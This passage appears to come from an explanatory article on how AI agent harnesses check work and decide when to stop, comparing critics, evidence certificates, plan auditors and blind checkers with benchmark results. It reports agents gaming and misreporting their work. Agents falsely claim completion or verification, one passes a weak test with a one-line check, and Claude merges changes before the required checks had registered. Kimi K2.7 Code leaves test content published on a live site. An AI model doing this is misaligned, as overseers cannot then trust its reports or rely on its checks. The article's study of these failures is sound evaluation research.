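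The three evaluations cost $10.39 of the $124.70 total, and the two rounds of repairs that followed cost $42.77, so most of the cost of checking came from the extra work it led to. Without the evaluator, the run would presumably have ended after the first build, with required functions missing. The check was also limited because Claude could operate the program but could not hear the result, and Prabaker and Wilson report that the music was poor.

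With the stronger model, Anthropic found that the evaluator was unnecessary on tasks the generator could already do reliably, but useful on tasks at the edge of the generator's ability.

### Self-checks and separate critics

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of organising checks. It tested seven coding models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, with three attempts at each task. In some designs, the harness rejected the agent's attempt to finish and told it to keep working. In others, the harness passed the work to a critic, the cheaper model Qwen3.7-Plus, which could run its own tests but not edit the work. The agent then received the critic's findings.

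| Check at the end of the run | Change in Terminal-Bench score | Cost relative to no check | Change in SWE-bench score | Cost relative to no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop rejected, agent rechecks its work (3 designs) | +2.1 to +6.0 points | 1.60–1.76 times | +4.1 to +6.2 points | 1.48–1.56 times |
| Separate critic (4 designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 points | 1.13–1.25 times | +3.9 to +6.6 points | 1.00–1.04 times |

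On SWE-bench, the best designs of each kind raised the score by about the same amount, so the critic's advantage there is mostly its lower cost. It costs less partly because the critic is a cheap model. A critic can also point to a particular fault. When work is rejected without explanation, the more expensive agent has to search for a fault that may not exist.

In one Terminal-Bench task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in log entries. It tested the pattern and declared the task complete. The critic tried an entry in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed it. The agent then corrected the pattern and passed. Self-checking can also do damage. When the harness asked Kimi K2.7 Code to recheck a website deployment, the model published test content to the site's branches, left it there and failed the task.

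The gains varied widely between models. On SWE-bench, the four critic designs raised Kimi K2.7 Code's score by 13.8 to 20.7 points, while the change for GLM-5.2 ranged from −3.4 to +5.7 points. Repeated reviews brought diminishing returns. The average score on Terminal-Bench was 62.7% with one round of review, 65.6% with two, and 66.1% with four.

### Evidence-carrying termination

A language model acting as a critic may accept an answer because it sounds plausible. For some tasks, an ordinary program can decide whether the work is done. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) replayed 336 recorded runs of small, two-step tasks under two stopping rules. When the harness relied on a progress marker in the model's messages, 114 runs ended correctly. Another 62 ended unfinished because the rule treated a missing marker as a reason to stop, and eight because the model wrongly marked the task as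 completed. When the harness made the decision itself, neither fault occurred and 164 runs ended correctly.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) develops a stricter method called evidence-carrying termination. The harness keeps a receipt for every tool call, recording whether the call succeeded, what value it returned, and which item and date the value concerns. To finish, the agent must submit a certificate that lists every required answer, along with the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it.

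Suppose that a task asks how much a shop's sales rose from March to April. The agent finds sales of 120 in March and 150 in April, and answers 30. Its certificate has to cite both receipts and name subtraction as the calculation. A program then checks that:

1. the certificate belongs to this task and matches the current log;
2. it covers every required answer and adds none that the task forbids;
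3. each receipt exists, records a successful call, and concerns the right shop and month;
4. the task allows the calculation, and repeating it gives 30.

If any check fails, the program sends the agent the reason and an instruction to continue. An agent that used February's figure by mistake would fail the third check, even if February's sales were also 120.

Liu tested the method in 576 runs, combining 24 database questions, two starting points, four stopping rules and three repetitions. The agent started either with all the evidence it needed or with something missing or wrong that it could still fix. Each run allowed up to four decisions and three more tool calls. The main analysis leaves out two questions reserved for a separate test, so each rule has 66 runs from each starting point. Liu mainly compares the method with a controller that combines an existing critic and a procedure for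 recovering from errors.

| Stopping rule | Unsupported stops in 66 incomplete starts | Supported completions in all 132 runs | Complete starts wrongly continued, of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic alone | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| Existing critic with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Language model that reads the full log | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The language model that read the full log accepted fewer unsupported answers than the controller, but it also rejected nearly a third of the completed runs. Evidence-carrying termination accepted no unsupported answers and rejected no completed runs.

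However, the new method prevented unsupported stops more often than it helped agents finish the task. It accepted all 66 runs that started complete, so only 31 of its 97 supported completions came from incomplete starts. The other 35 incomplete starts never reached an accepted answer. Compared with the controller, the method had 40 fewer unsupported stops but only five more supported completions. It mainly left runs openly unfinished that would otherwise have ended with an unsupported answer. It also used an average of 0.9 more decisions and about 4,650 more tokens per run, which cost about a quarter of a cent.

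The setting favours the method because Liu generated the databases and planted the faults, most of which correspond directly to something the program checks. The method accepted no unsupported stops in 18 runs with three new kinds of fault, compared with six for the controller, but that is a small sample. All the runs were short and used a single model setup.

The larger obstacle to using the method elsewhere is that it needs a trusted list of required answers and permitted calculations, which the agent can't write during the run. A database question can come with such a list, but a request for a web application usually doesn't. The certificate also shows only that the recorded evidence supports the answer, so the program would accept a wrong sales figure if a tool returned one.

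### Requirements missing from the list

A harness can ask a language model to write the list of requirements, but the model may leave something out. In *Goal-Autopilot*, Deng (2026) built a harness in which a model first turns the request into steps, each with a test that a computer can run. The harness declares the task done only after every test has passed. Deng proves that the goal has then been achieved if three assumptions hold: no test passes when it should fail, the harness cannot declare the task done without the tests, and the tests together cover the whole goal. The third assumption fails if the model's plan omits a test for part of the goal.

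That assumption failed for one weak model in three of seven small programming tasks. One task was to write a program that rejects several kinds of dangerous file path, including absolute paths and links to other locations. The model's plan reduced these requirements to a single test that the program raises an error. The agent passed the test with a one-line check, and the harness declared the task done. Checking the work against the plan could not have found the fault, because the agent had done everything in the plan.

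Deng then added an auditor that compares the plan with the wording of the request before work begins. The auditor removed all three false successes, but all seven tasks stalled, including two the same model had completed without it.

The same trade-off appears in a larger test, with 1,050 runs for each harness. Goal-Autopilot falsely declared success in 0.95% of its runs. StateFlow, a similar harness that doesn't enforce the tests, did so in 25.05%. But 928 of Goal-Autopilot's runs stalled, and in 866 of those the auditor had rejected the plan before the agent took any action. Goal-Autopilot solved none of the software repairs in 750 attempts and falsely declared success in five. On the smaller tasks, where it completed some work, its false-success rate of 1.67% was not reliably lower than StateFlow's 3.33%.

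Deng argues that a stalled run is recoverable, but a wrong patch already in use may not be. That is a good reason to prefer stalling when nobody is watching. But the low rate of false success comes mostly from the harness refusing to start, which any harness could do, so it is little evidence of how well the tests judge finished work.

An agent can also follow a rule about checking its work without achieving the rule's purpose. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a project where Claude was instructed to write tests for every new behaviour. It wrote 154 tests, but none covered the application's core flow. It also merged changes before the automatic checks had registered, so the rule against merging code with failing checks never applied. This is one developer's account, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

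When a task comes without a usable test, the agent has to invent its own standard for success. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 Terminal-Bench tasks that Kimi K3 had failed in one harness. In every final report, the agent claimed to have verified each requirement. In three cases, it had noticed a discrepancy while checking and blamed something outside the work it was delivering, such as a fault in its own test.

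*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses an auditor to spell out conditions that the request only implies. In one task, the agent had to write a program that produces the same image as an existing program whose source code it couldn't see. The auditor also checked the output with the original program removed. Otherwise, a program that secretly ran the original could have passed just by producing a matching image.

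### Evaluators that repeat the agent's mistake

Even with a complete list, an evaluator may misread the task in the same way the agent did. *StateAct* (2026) measured this on 108 long office and computer tasks. When the agent tried to finish, a separate checker received only the original instruction and access to the computer. It could not see the agent's plan, messages or reasons for finishing, so a persuasive account of the work could not mislead it. It had to find the relevant files or records, and it could send the agent back to work up to three times.

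The check was good at finding incomplete results. In one run, it found that the calendar contained only eight of the 14 events the agent should have imported, although a separate copy of the file was complete. But it ultimately accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Only 14 of those 68 had faults in form or location, which such a check could reasonably have caught. Most of the others contained wrong values or errors of reasoning, and the check missed them because it interpreted the same source in the same way as the agent and reached the same wrong answer.

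These final verdicts understate the check's usefulness because they leave out faults that the agent fixed after a rejection. The check sent work back in 28 runs, six of which ended in complete success. It could also catch a wrong value when it read the source differently from the agent. In a task with 40 customer records, it found that one entry came from an outdated source, and the agent corrected it. The agent fully completed 26.9% of the tasks with the check and 23.1% without it, a difference of four tasks that could be partly or entirely due to chance.

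A task-specific test written by someone who knows the answer would catch many of the errors this check accepted. But each new task would need a new test, and in ordinary work users often give an agent a task because nobody knows the answer yet.
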